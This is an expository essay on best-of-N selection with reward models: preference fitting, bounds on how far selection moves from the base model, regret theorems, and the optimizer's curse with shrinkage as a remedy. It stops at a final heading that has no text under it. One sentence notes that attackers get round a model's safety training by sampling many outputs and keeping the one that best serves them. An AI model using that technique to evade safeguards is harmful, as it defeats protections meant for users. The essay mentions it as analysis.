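# Why returning the answer a reward model ranks highest is not a safe final policy

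## How a reward model chooses among candidate answers

A language model writes by drawing one word fragment (a token) after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Best-of-N selection uses this variety by generating several answers to one question. A second network, the reward model, scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The reward model takes the place of a human who would otherwise have to read every candidate.

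The method needs only samples and scores and does not change the model that writes the candidates (the base model), so it suits a developer who cannot retrain that model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant using feedback from drivers. The manufacturer cares about the true reward, meaning the quality that the score should track. But nobody can observe the true reward when choosing an answer, and the score is a prediction of it that contains errors.

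### Fitting scores to human choices

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or grade one on a fixed scale, so developers mostly collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset of such comparisons. When asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. The record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no grade.

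To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

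Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the first answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. The developer takes a trained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. Training then adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The size of the penalty's gradient with respect to the score gap is $1-P$, which is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the unexpected one, so unexpected choices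 change the scores more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that adding 100 to both would leave the probability at 73%. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, training does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. A recipe that scores 5 need not be better than a legal summary that scores 3. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) addresses this by replacing each raw score with the probability that a new answer from the base model would score lower, which has the same meaning for every prompt. Choosing among answers to a single prompt does not require this adjustment.

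The formula also relies on several assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything that matters about an answer, only the gap between scores affects the choice, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who the rater is. These assumptions often fail in practice. Liu and colleagues stress that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, but the standard model uses one set of answer scores for all of them.

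For mathematics and code, developers can instead train a reward model on answers already marked right or wrong. Its score then estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so scores can be compared across prompts.

### Best-of-N selection as a policy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the procedure in three lines. For a given prompt:

1. Draw N answers independently from the base model.
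2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

If several answers tie for the top score, the system picks one of them at random. If there is only one candidate (N = 1), the user gets the base model's ordinary answer. The base model writes every candidate, so selection can make a rare answer common but cannot produce one that the base model would never write. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't affect which answer is selected, because the order stays the same.

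A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer in each situation. Best-of-N may look too mechanical for that, since step 3 always takes the maximum. But the candidates are random, so the answer is random too, and one can write down its distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers share a score, then, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*,

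$$P_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that none of the N draws scores higher than $y$. The second term subtracts the probability that all N score lower than $y$, which means $y$ was never drawn.

Suppose the base model has only three answers to a prompt: a weak one it gives 50% of the time, a middling one it gives 40% of the time, and a high-scoring one it gives 10% of the time. The system returns the high-scoring answer in 34% of cases with N = 4 and in 81% with N = 16. The weak answer's share falls to 6% and then to almost zero. Each value of N therefore produces a different policy from the same two networks, and raising N shifts probability towards answers the reward model scores highly.

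### Three uses of the same scores

When best-of-N is used to answer a user, its pick goes straight to them, so a bad pick means they get a bad answer. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

Developers also use the scores to choose training data. In rejection sampling, the current model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the current model further on the highest-scoring answers. Users don't see the selected answers directly, and the developer has time to inspect or filter them. Lambert describes two ways of choosing: keeping the best answer to each prompt, or keeping the best answers in the whole pool. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers to each, the five best answers in the pool include two to the third prompt and none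 to the fifth. Choosing from the whole pool looks hard to justify with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because it compares scores across prompts.

A developer who can pay for a few thousand more comparisons has to decide which pairs of answers to show raters. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison gives the most information about the reward model when the two answers differ a lot in their features and the outcome is hard to predict. For a given difference in features, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, so a pair at 95% gives about a fifth as much information as a pair at 50%. Choosing comparisons this way is called active learning. A high score is therefore not much of a reason to show raters an answer, and an answer with an uncertain score may be very useful to rate even if it would be a poor choice to send to a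 user.

Best-of-N is also used to make training comparisons. A rater or another judge picks the best of N answers, and the developer pairs it with either the worst answer or a random one from the same batch. Pukdee and colleagues find that a larger N makes each pair more clear-cut but leaves middling answers rarely compared with one another.

The claim that best-of-N is not a safe final policy is about the answers users receive, and "safe" here means more than "unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Schweisthal and colleagues use the word in a similar way for a rule they call Safe Improvement, which sets N from logged data. For each N, the rule estimates a plausible range for the gain in true reward over the base model and takes the low end. It then picks the N with the highest low-end estimate, or N = 1 if none is above zero. With enough data, the rule has a high probability of doing at least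 as well on average as the base model.

A final policy is safe if a developer can keep applying it to every prompt, without further checks on its choices, and still expect answers with high true reward. A policy that never helps anyone build a weapon would still be unsafe in this sense if it regularly gave accountants the wrong formula.

### One choice or a sequence of choices

Best-of-N treats each prompt as a separate problem. The system picks an answer and receives a reward for it, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines pulls one lever and collects the payout, and the pull does not change the machines. The "context" is what the gambler can see before choosing, which for a language model is the prompt.

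In a Markov decision process, by contrast, each choice also changes the situation for the next one. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. If the room is five degrees too cold, turning the heater on may earn nothing this minute, but it is still the right action because it warms the room over the following minutes.

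A full description of such a process lists the possible states and actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also sets a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much later rewards count. The aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

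*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that a sequential decision problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state.

A conversation fits this description. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state as the full history of messages and the action as the assistant's next message. The user's response, which depends on that message, completes the next state. Most training against reward models ignores this dependence. Lambert lists the lack of state transitions as one of the main differences between ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where prompts come from a fixed dataset and the answer to one does not determine the next.

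Papers also use the term "Markov decision process" in a different sense, for the writing of a single answer, during which no user replies. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The next state is certain because the new token is added to the end of the text, and the reward is zero until the answer is complete. Once the candidates are finished, that process is over, and choosing one of them is a bandit problem again.

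### Regret, coverage and win rate

Regret is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a specified better one. If the better policy would solve 80 of 100 mathematics problems and best-of-N solves 72, the regret of best-of-N is 0.08 per problem. The regret would be larger if the comparison policy were better, so the figure can't be interpreted without knowing which policy was used.

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to the answers that a better policy would return. Huang and colleagues measure it as the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better policy's answers. A large ratio means poor coverage. If the better policy always returns one particular answer and the base model writes that answer 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. Even 100 samples from the base model would then have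 only a 63% chance of including that answer for the reward model to choose.

A policy's win rate is how often a judge prefers its answer to another policy's, with ties counting as half. For example, 55 wins and 10 ties in 100 pairs make a win rate of 60%. Jacobson and colleagues compute rank as a win rate against the base model, with the reward model as judge. People comparing the same pairs could prefer different answers.

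Researchers do not all agree on whether average true reward or win rate is the better measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) favour win rate for open-ended tasks. They argue that if people only ever compare answers, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it puts answers in. That seems fair as a point about measurement, but win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A policy that wins 60 comparisons narrowly and loses 40 disastrously gets the same 60% as one whose 40 losses are narrow. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures rank policies identically, so the choice between them does not matter.

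### The spreadsheet example

A user writes "my spreadsheet total is wrong", and the base model produces three candidate replies. The table shows the reward model's score for each reply and its standard error, the typical size of the error in that score.

| Reply | Content | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A standard fix | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B | A long and unusual answer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
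| C | A clarifying question | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Best-of-N looks only at the score column, and it returns B.

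## The case for returning the top-scored answer

Best-of-N returns reply B in the spreadsheet example despite the large standard error on its score, and there are good reasons to let it. A developer can change N or swap in another reward model without retraining anything. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also cites several earlier studies in which best-of-N beat reinforcement learning and other more elaborate methods at the same distance from the base model. Meta trained its Llama 2 models partly on answers that best-of-N had picked.

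Another advantage is that the rule uses only the order of the scores for one prompt, so it works even though Bradley–Terry scores can't be compared across prompts. A rule that keeps sampling until an answer scores above 3 would need a score of 3 to mean the same thing for every prompt.

The rule can also return only answers that the base model itself writes. On its own, this is weak reassurance, because a language model can write almost anything with some tiny probability, but a simple bound makes it much stronger.

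### The N-fold bound

Suppose the base model writes answer $y$ with probability $p$. Best-of-N can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the N candidates. Each draw has probability $p$ of producing it, and the chance that at least one draw does so cannot exceed the sum of the N separate chances:

$$P_N(y) \le P(y \text{ is among the } N \text{ candidates}) \le Np.$$

Selection therefore makes any answer at most N times as likely. The derivation does not depend on the reward model, so the bound holds however bad the scores are, even if an adversary chose them.

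If an answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and N = 16, best-of-N returns it at most 16 times in 10,000, or 1 time in 625. If the reward model ranks it above every other answer, the exact probability is $1-0.9999^{16}$, or 0.1599%, just under the 0.16% bound. If its score is the median of the base model's scores, the probability is about 1 in 20 million.

Selection multiplies a rare answer's probability by roughly $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher. With N = 16, that factor is about 14 for an answer at the 99th percentile of scores and 3.3 at the 90th. Below about the 83rd percentile, the factor is less than 1, so selection makes those answers rarer.

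The bound also applies to whole categories of answers, because the probabilities of the individual answers add up. If 1 in 10,000 of the base model's answers contains dangerous medical advice, then at most 1 in 625 best-of-16 answers does. A developer who has measured the base model's rate of harmful answers can therefore calculate an upper limit on the new policy's rate before running it.

Other ways of using the scores can raise an answer's probability much more than returning the top-scored answer can. A common aim in reinforcement learning is a policy that multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the base model. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that policy can make a rare answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues consider this exponential growth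 a drawback, partly because imitating such a policy by sampling would take an enormous number of candidates.

The ceiling is low only when N is low. With N = 8,192, which Huang and colleagues use in experiments, the 1-in-10,000 answer can reach the user 56% of the time if it has the top score. Attackers exploit this by sampling many times and keeping the output that best serves their purpose, which Beirami and colleagues note is an effective way to get around a model's safety training.

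### Distance from the base model

The N-fold bound limits the change in any one answer. To measure how far the whole policy has moved, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_N \,\|\, P_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_N}\left[\log\frac{P_N(y)}{P_1(y)}\right]$$

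Here $P_1$ is the base model and the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means the two policies are identical. Developers like to keep the divergence small because they expect a policy close to the base model to keep most of that model's abilities, including those the reward model does not measure.

Since no ratio exceeds N, the divergence cannot exceed $\log N$. The usual formula is a little lower:

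$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The derivation assumes there are so many possible answers that no two draws coincide. We can then replace each answer with its rank $u$ among the base model's answers, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. That density is also the ratio inside the logarithm, so we average $\log N + (N-1)\log u$ over the best of N draws. Its $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, which gives the formula.

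Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact for any model, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability $1-1/2^N$. As N grows, the policy approaches always returning that answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

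| N | Formula | Exact divergence with two equally likely answers | Highest possible win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98.5% |

The formula becomes inaccurate when the base model often gives the same answer in separate draws. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two draws match. If two draws match once in a million times, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long essays, which rarely match. It was already noticeably too high at about 20 candidates for "What is the capital of France?", because the model they tested tends to give the same few answers. Papers that relied on the formula overstated how far best-of-N moves from the base model, which counted against the method.

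The last column of the table comes from a symmetry argument. If we draw N + 1 answers from the base model, give N of them to best-of-N and keep one as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Ties can only lower this probability.

This is a high win rate for such a small divergence. The rule that samples until an answer clears a threshold also wins 80% of its comparisons if the threshold admits the top 40% of answers, but its divergence is 0.92, against 0.64 for best-of-4. It needs fewer samples, however, averaging 2.5 instead of 4. Beirami and colleagues find in their examples that the win rate of best-of-N is close to the highest that any policy could reach at the same divergence.

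However, all these comparisons judge answers by the reward model's own scores. They show that best-of-N is an efficient way to get high scores, which is only useful if high scores go with good answers. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) make this point about near-optimality results in general in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, where they say that how well the rule works depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

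### Win rate when the scores contain errors

Sriraman and Block give the best available answer to that worry. They judge win rate by the true reward and ask how good the reward model has to be. They measure its quality by its *pairwise error* $\varepsilon$, an average over pairs of answers that the base model gives to the same prompt. A pair counts as 0 if the scores and the true rewards agree on its order, 1 if they reverse it, and one half if only one of them has a tie. If there are no ties, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ means that the reward model misorders one such pair in fifty on average.

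Huang and colleagues, like others in earlier theoretical work, measured a reward model's error as the mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes this error without changing which answer is selected. Calculating the error also requires a true numerical reward for each answer, and they doubt that such numbers exist when people only compare answers.

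Scores can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Scores that are exactly twice the true rewards have no pairwise error but can have a large squared error. If three answers have true rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, errors of 0.02 can put them in the wrong order even though the squared error is only 0.0004.

The theorem bounds the win-rate regret of best-of-N against any better policy, and its proof shows why best-of-N works. Sriraman and Block first cap the better policy so that no answer is more than $M$ times as likely as under the base model. The probability removed by the cap, written $\mathcal{E}_M$, is the loss due to poor coverage. Suppose the better policy always returns the same answer, which the base model writes 1% of the time. A cap of $M=10$ then removes 90% of that answer's probability, and a cap of $M=100$ removes none.

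The next step is to imitate the capped policy using only N candidates from the base model. The imitation goes through the candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability that depends on how much the capped policy favours it. The chance that it accepts none is at most $e^{-N/M}$. Best-of-N scores at least as well as this imitation because it returns the highest-scoring of the same candidates.

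What remains is to replace the score with the true reward as judge. On the base model's own answers the two judges differ by $\varepsilon$ on average. The capped policy makes no answer more than $M$ times as likely, so for its answers the difference is at most $M\varepsilon$. By the N-fold bound, it is at most $N\varepsilon$ for best-of-N. Adding up the losses gives

$$\text{win-rate regret} \le \mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-N/M} + N\varepsilon.$$

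Suppose that the reward model misorders one pair in 1,000 ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) and that the better policy makes no answer more than $M = 10$ times as likely as the base model does. The better policy can then win at most 95% of comparisons with the base model. An ordinary answer from the base model wins 50%, so its win rate is at most 45 percentage points lower. For best-of-N, the bound on this gap is 35 points at N = 4 and 6 points at N = 40. It rises to 21 points at N = 200 because the $N\varepsilon$ term keeps growing, and best-of-N can perform worse when N is large.

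Sriraman and Block also prove that no other rule that only samples and scores answers can guarantee much better results than best-of-N. In their worst case, the reward model gives every answer the same score while a small set of answers is truly better than the rest, so no rule can find that set from the scores. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N's guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of this limit, which is the sense in which they call it optimal. It also doesn't waste samples, since even with a perfect reward model, any rule needs roughly $M$ candidates to match a policy that makes some answers $M$ times as likely.

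A rule that is optimal in this sense can still perform badly. If the reward model misorders one pair in ten, the $M\varepsilon$ term in the example is already 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, though the theorem would still rule out a much better worst-case guarantee for any other rule. The result also doesn't carry over to average true reward. Sriraman and Block show that the pairwise error can be tiny while the loss in average true reward is arbitrarily large, because pairwise error, like win rate, ignores how much better one answer is than another.

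### A guarantee for average true reward

For average true reward, the best guarantee comes from Huang and colleagues, who otherwise argue for a more complex rule. It requires what they call uniform coverage, which replaces the average probability ratio in ordinary coverage with the largest ratio for any answer, here written $C$. Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the base model's answers, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. If N is at least $C$, then up to a constant factor

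$$\text{regret} \lesssim e^{-N/C} + \delta\sqrt{N}.$$

The exponential term is the risk that none of the candidates is as good as the better policy's answers. The $\delta\sqrt{N}$ term comes from the N-fold bound. Selection can multiply the mean squared error by at most N, so it can multiply the typical error by at most $\sqrt{N}$. If the typical error is 0.05 on the base model's answers, it is at most 0.20 on the answers that best-of-16 returns. Setting N to about $C\log(1/\delta)$ balances the two risks and gives a regret of about $\delta\sqrt{C\log(1/\delta)}$. Apart from the logarithm, this regret depends on $\delta$ in the same way as the limit that Huang and colleagues prove for every possible rule.

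Uniform coverage is realistic when answers are either right or wrong. If the base model solves a problem 25% of the time, a policy that returns only its correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each of them four times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 4. About a dozen candidates should then be enough when $\delta$ is 0.05.

Open-ended writing is different because ratios multiply from token to token. A policy that is 10% more likely than the base model to write each of 200 tokens is about 190 million times more likely to write the whole answer. Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far above the average in general, and they prove only a weaker guarantee for best-of-N when only the average is small.

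Their experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the theory favours best-of-N. Sriraman and Block say that tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complex rule there, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Their claim deserves some weight because Block co-wrote both papers, but the published tables don't test it, because they fix N at 8,192 and tune only the complex rule. In those tables, the complex rule had the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons and best-of-N in 15, with one tie, and many of the gaps were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues say the two rules perform similarly when best-of-N is properly tuned. That seems the safer reading, and it still supports using best-of-N, since most developers will sensibly choose a one-line rule if it does as well as an elaborate one.

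Best-of-N did best with good reward models. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-N raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems by 64% relative to the base model, while the complex rule raised it by 53%. Huang and colleagues also plotted that reward model's scores for one problem. The highest-scoring answer was right, so with enough candidates best-of-N would always get that problem right.

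### What the defence assumes

All of these guarantees need a well-chosen N, and the right choice depends on quantities the developer can't see. In the win-rate example, the best N was about 40 for a reward model that misorders one pair in 1,000. If it misorders one in 100 instead, the best N is 16, and the bound at N = 40 is 51 points, worse than the 45 points an ordinary answer from the base model could lose. Error and coverage also vary from prompt to prompt, so an N tuned on average may be wrong for a particular question. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that stays safe as N grows, but it has its own setting to tune.

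The guarantees also concern error on typical candidates. Suppose the base model writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model always scores that kind far too high. Only about 0.2% of pairs include one, so these mistakes barely affect the pairwise error. But best-of-40 can return such an answer 4% of the time. Reply B in the spreadsheet example is long and unusual, so a low average error on ordinary replies is a poor reason to trust its score of 0.80.

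Both theorems concern the reward for a single answer to a single prompt. Reply C, the clarifying question, would count as a loss under them if its own reward were lower, even if the user's next message made a much better answer possible.

Finally, the theorems assume a fixed reward model. Drawing more candidates provides more information about what the base model can write and how the reward model scores it, but nothing new about the true reward. This is not a drawback if the developer never plans to update the reward model. But developers who plan to update it using feedback on the answers users see have another reason to care which answers the system returns, although under some conditions a system can learn enough from its top picks alone.

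## Why the highest score tends to overstate quality

Scores can be right on average for every answer and still be too high for the highest-scoring answer. Picking the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose scores happen to be much too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that people who follow these recommendations should expect, on average, to get less value than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis.

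### The optimizer's curse

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and trusts that estimate will overestimate the option's value by 0.85 on average.

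The overestimate scales with the size of the errors. If three equally good replies had scores with standard errors of 0.30, the top score would be about 0.25 too high on average. The overestimate also grows with the number of replies, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two replies, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty.

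The general proof is short. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. The estimate $\hat v_w$ is at least as high as $\hat v_b$, because $w$ won, and the true value $v_w$ is no higher than $v_b$. Therefore

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The best option does not depend on the estimates, and its own estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The winner's overestimate must therefore average at least zero. This argument does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

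The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the true values of three options are one error standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. If they are two standard deviations apart, these figures are 92% and 0.21. The overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation mistake, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than it first reported as the options grow further apart. Candidates that one base model writes for the same prompt will often be close in quality, so best-of-N will often be near the worst case.

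Errors that all the options share do less damage than independent ones. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors always match, the average overestimate is zero. Selection goes wrong only when errors differ between options, so a reward model that scores every answer to a prompt 0.2 too high will still pick the right one.

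### Shrinking scores towards the average

The highest score can overstate quality even when the reward model's scores are unbiased. Scores are unbiased if the scores that a particular answer might have received average out to its true quality. But the system has only the score to go on, so it needs the average quality of all the answers that might have received that score. If most answers are middling, many of the very high scores belong to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

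Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is a description of how good such answers usually are. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are normal with standard deviation $s$. The best estimate of an answer's true reward is then

$$m + \alpha\,(\text{score} - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(s/\tau)^2}.$$

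Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of an answer's lead over the average that remains after shrinkage. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, $\alpha$ is one half.

In the spreadsheet example, let true rewards for replies to this kind of message average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Reply | Score | Standard error | Share of lead that survives | Shrunk estimate |
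|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard fix) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| B (long, unusual answer) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| C (clarifying question) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Reply B falls from first place to last. Its standard error is twice the spread of true rewards, so four fifths of its lead over the average disappears. B would need a score above 1.40 to overtake A. With its actual score of 0.80, it would have stayed first if its standard error had been below about 0.12.

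Shrinkage changes the winner here only because the standard errors differ. If all the answers share a prior and have normal errors of the same size, $\alpha$ is the same for all of them and their order doesn't change. With a standard error of 0.30 for every reply, the estimates would be 0.54 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.52 for C. B would still be the right choice, but its expected quality would be 0.56 rather than 0.80. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice is worth, and that the choice itself need not be bad.

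An inflated estimate can still do harm if something else depends on it. For example, a developer might send any answer that scores above 0.75 straight to the user and pass the rest to a human, so B would go out unreviewed. But the curse alone is not a reason to avoid drawing more candidates. Suppose that true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.15. Going from four candidates to sixteen raises the average top score from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average true reward of the selected answer from 0.61 to 0.69, so half of the gain in score is real improvement. Under other assumptions, selecting from more candidates can lower the true reward. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, describe a simple model of skill plus noise in which harder selection first raises and then lowers the average skill of those selected.

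Unequal errors are a much more serious problem. The blogger titotal shows this in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) by simulating a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes, whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half of the programmes are well studied, with errors of 50 lives, and half are speculative, with errors of 200. The speculative programmes are no better on average, but one of them gets the top estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it is usually a mistake. Funding the well-studied programme with the highest estimate instead saves nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then picks a well-studied programme 90% of the time and makes the right choice between the two front-runners 75% of the time.

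Training pairs contain many standard fixes and few long, unusual answers, so a reward model has less evidence about the unusual ones and its scores for them are plausibly less accurate. Huang and colleagues also attribute the danger of returning the top-scoring answer to rare answers, whose scores are more prone to error.

An ordinary reward model outputs one number, without the standard error of 0.30 or the prior, and B's fall depends on both. If long, unusual replies to such messages were really worth more than 0.65 on average, B would deserve to win despite its large standard error. Ben-Haim questions the Bayesian remedy in general, asking where its probabilities are supposed to come from. As titotal points out, the evaluator never sees true values, so it is hard to separate real differences from errors, and anyone who overlooks shared errors will correct too much. Smith and Winkler's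 method, which they call "disciplined skepticism", requires numbers that a developer must first find a way to estimate.

### How N magnifies the errors

Huang and colleagues bound the damage without assuming a prior or normal errors. Their general guarantee replaces $C$, the largest factor by which the better policy makes any answer likelier, with ordinary coverage $\bar C$, the average of that factor over the better policy's answers. The typical score error $\delta$ and the range of rewards are as before. Once N is at least a constant times $\bar C\log(1/\delta)$, then up to a constant factor

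$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\bar C\,\log(1/\delta)}{N} + \delta\sqrt{N}.$$

The fraction is the loss from not having good enough candidates. The proof again caps the better policy at $M$ times the base model's probabilities. Because the average factor is $\bar C$, at most a share $\bar C/M$ of the better policy's answers can have factors above $M$. If the average is 4, for example, at most 4% of them can have factors above 100. With $M$ set to $N/\log(1/\delta)$, an imitation of the capped policy rejects every candidate with probability only about $\delta$, and $\bar C/M$ becomes the fraction in the bound. This loss falls only like $1/N$, rather than exponentially as it does under uniform coverage, because some of the better policy's answers may be far rarer under the base model than the average factor would imply.

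The $\delta\sqrt N$ term, which is the same as $\sqrt{N\delta^2}$, is the cost of trusting the scores. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the score of answer $y$, and let $w(y) = P_N(y)/P_1(y)$ be the factor by which selection makes that answer likelier. To average the errors over the answers that best-of-N returns, we can average them over the base model's answers and weight each one by $w$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two parts:

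$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_N}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}\big[w(y)\,|e(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}[w(y)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}[e(y)^2]}.$$

The last factor is $\delta$. The other factor contains the average of $w^2$ over the base model's answers. Weighting the base model's probabilities by $w$ gives the best-of-N probabilities, so this average equals the average of $w$ over the answers that best-of-N returns. By the N-fold bound, $w$ never exceeds $N$, so neither does the average. The product is therefore at most $\sqrt N\,\delta$.

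Suppose the base model gives a fluent but worthless answer 1% of the time. The reward model scores that answer 1 when its true reward is 0, and scores every other answer correctly and below 1. The mean squared error is 0.01, so $\delta$ is 0.1. Best-of-10 returns the worthless answer 9.6% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time, so the reward model is wrong about most of what best-of-100 returns even though it is right about 99% of what the base model writes. The average error rises from 0.01 for a single draw to 0.096 for best-of-10 and 0.63 for best-of-100, where the inequality gives limits of 0.32 and 1.

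The next table shows both quantities for $\bar C = 4$ and $\delta = 0.01$. I set the theorem's unspecified constants to 1, so the pattern is more informative than the individual figures.

| N | Cost of missing good candidates | Cost of trusting the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
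| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest at about 240 candidates. But the total is only an upper bound on regret, so regret can stay low even as the total rises.

### Why tuning N may not be enough

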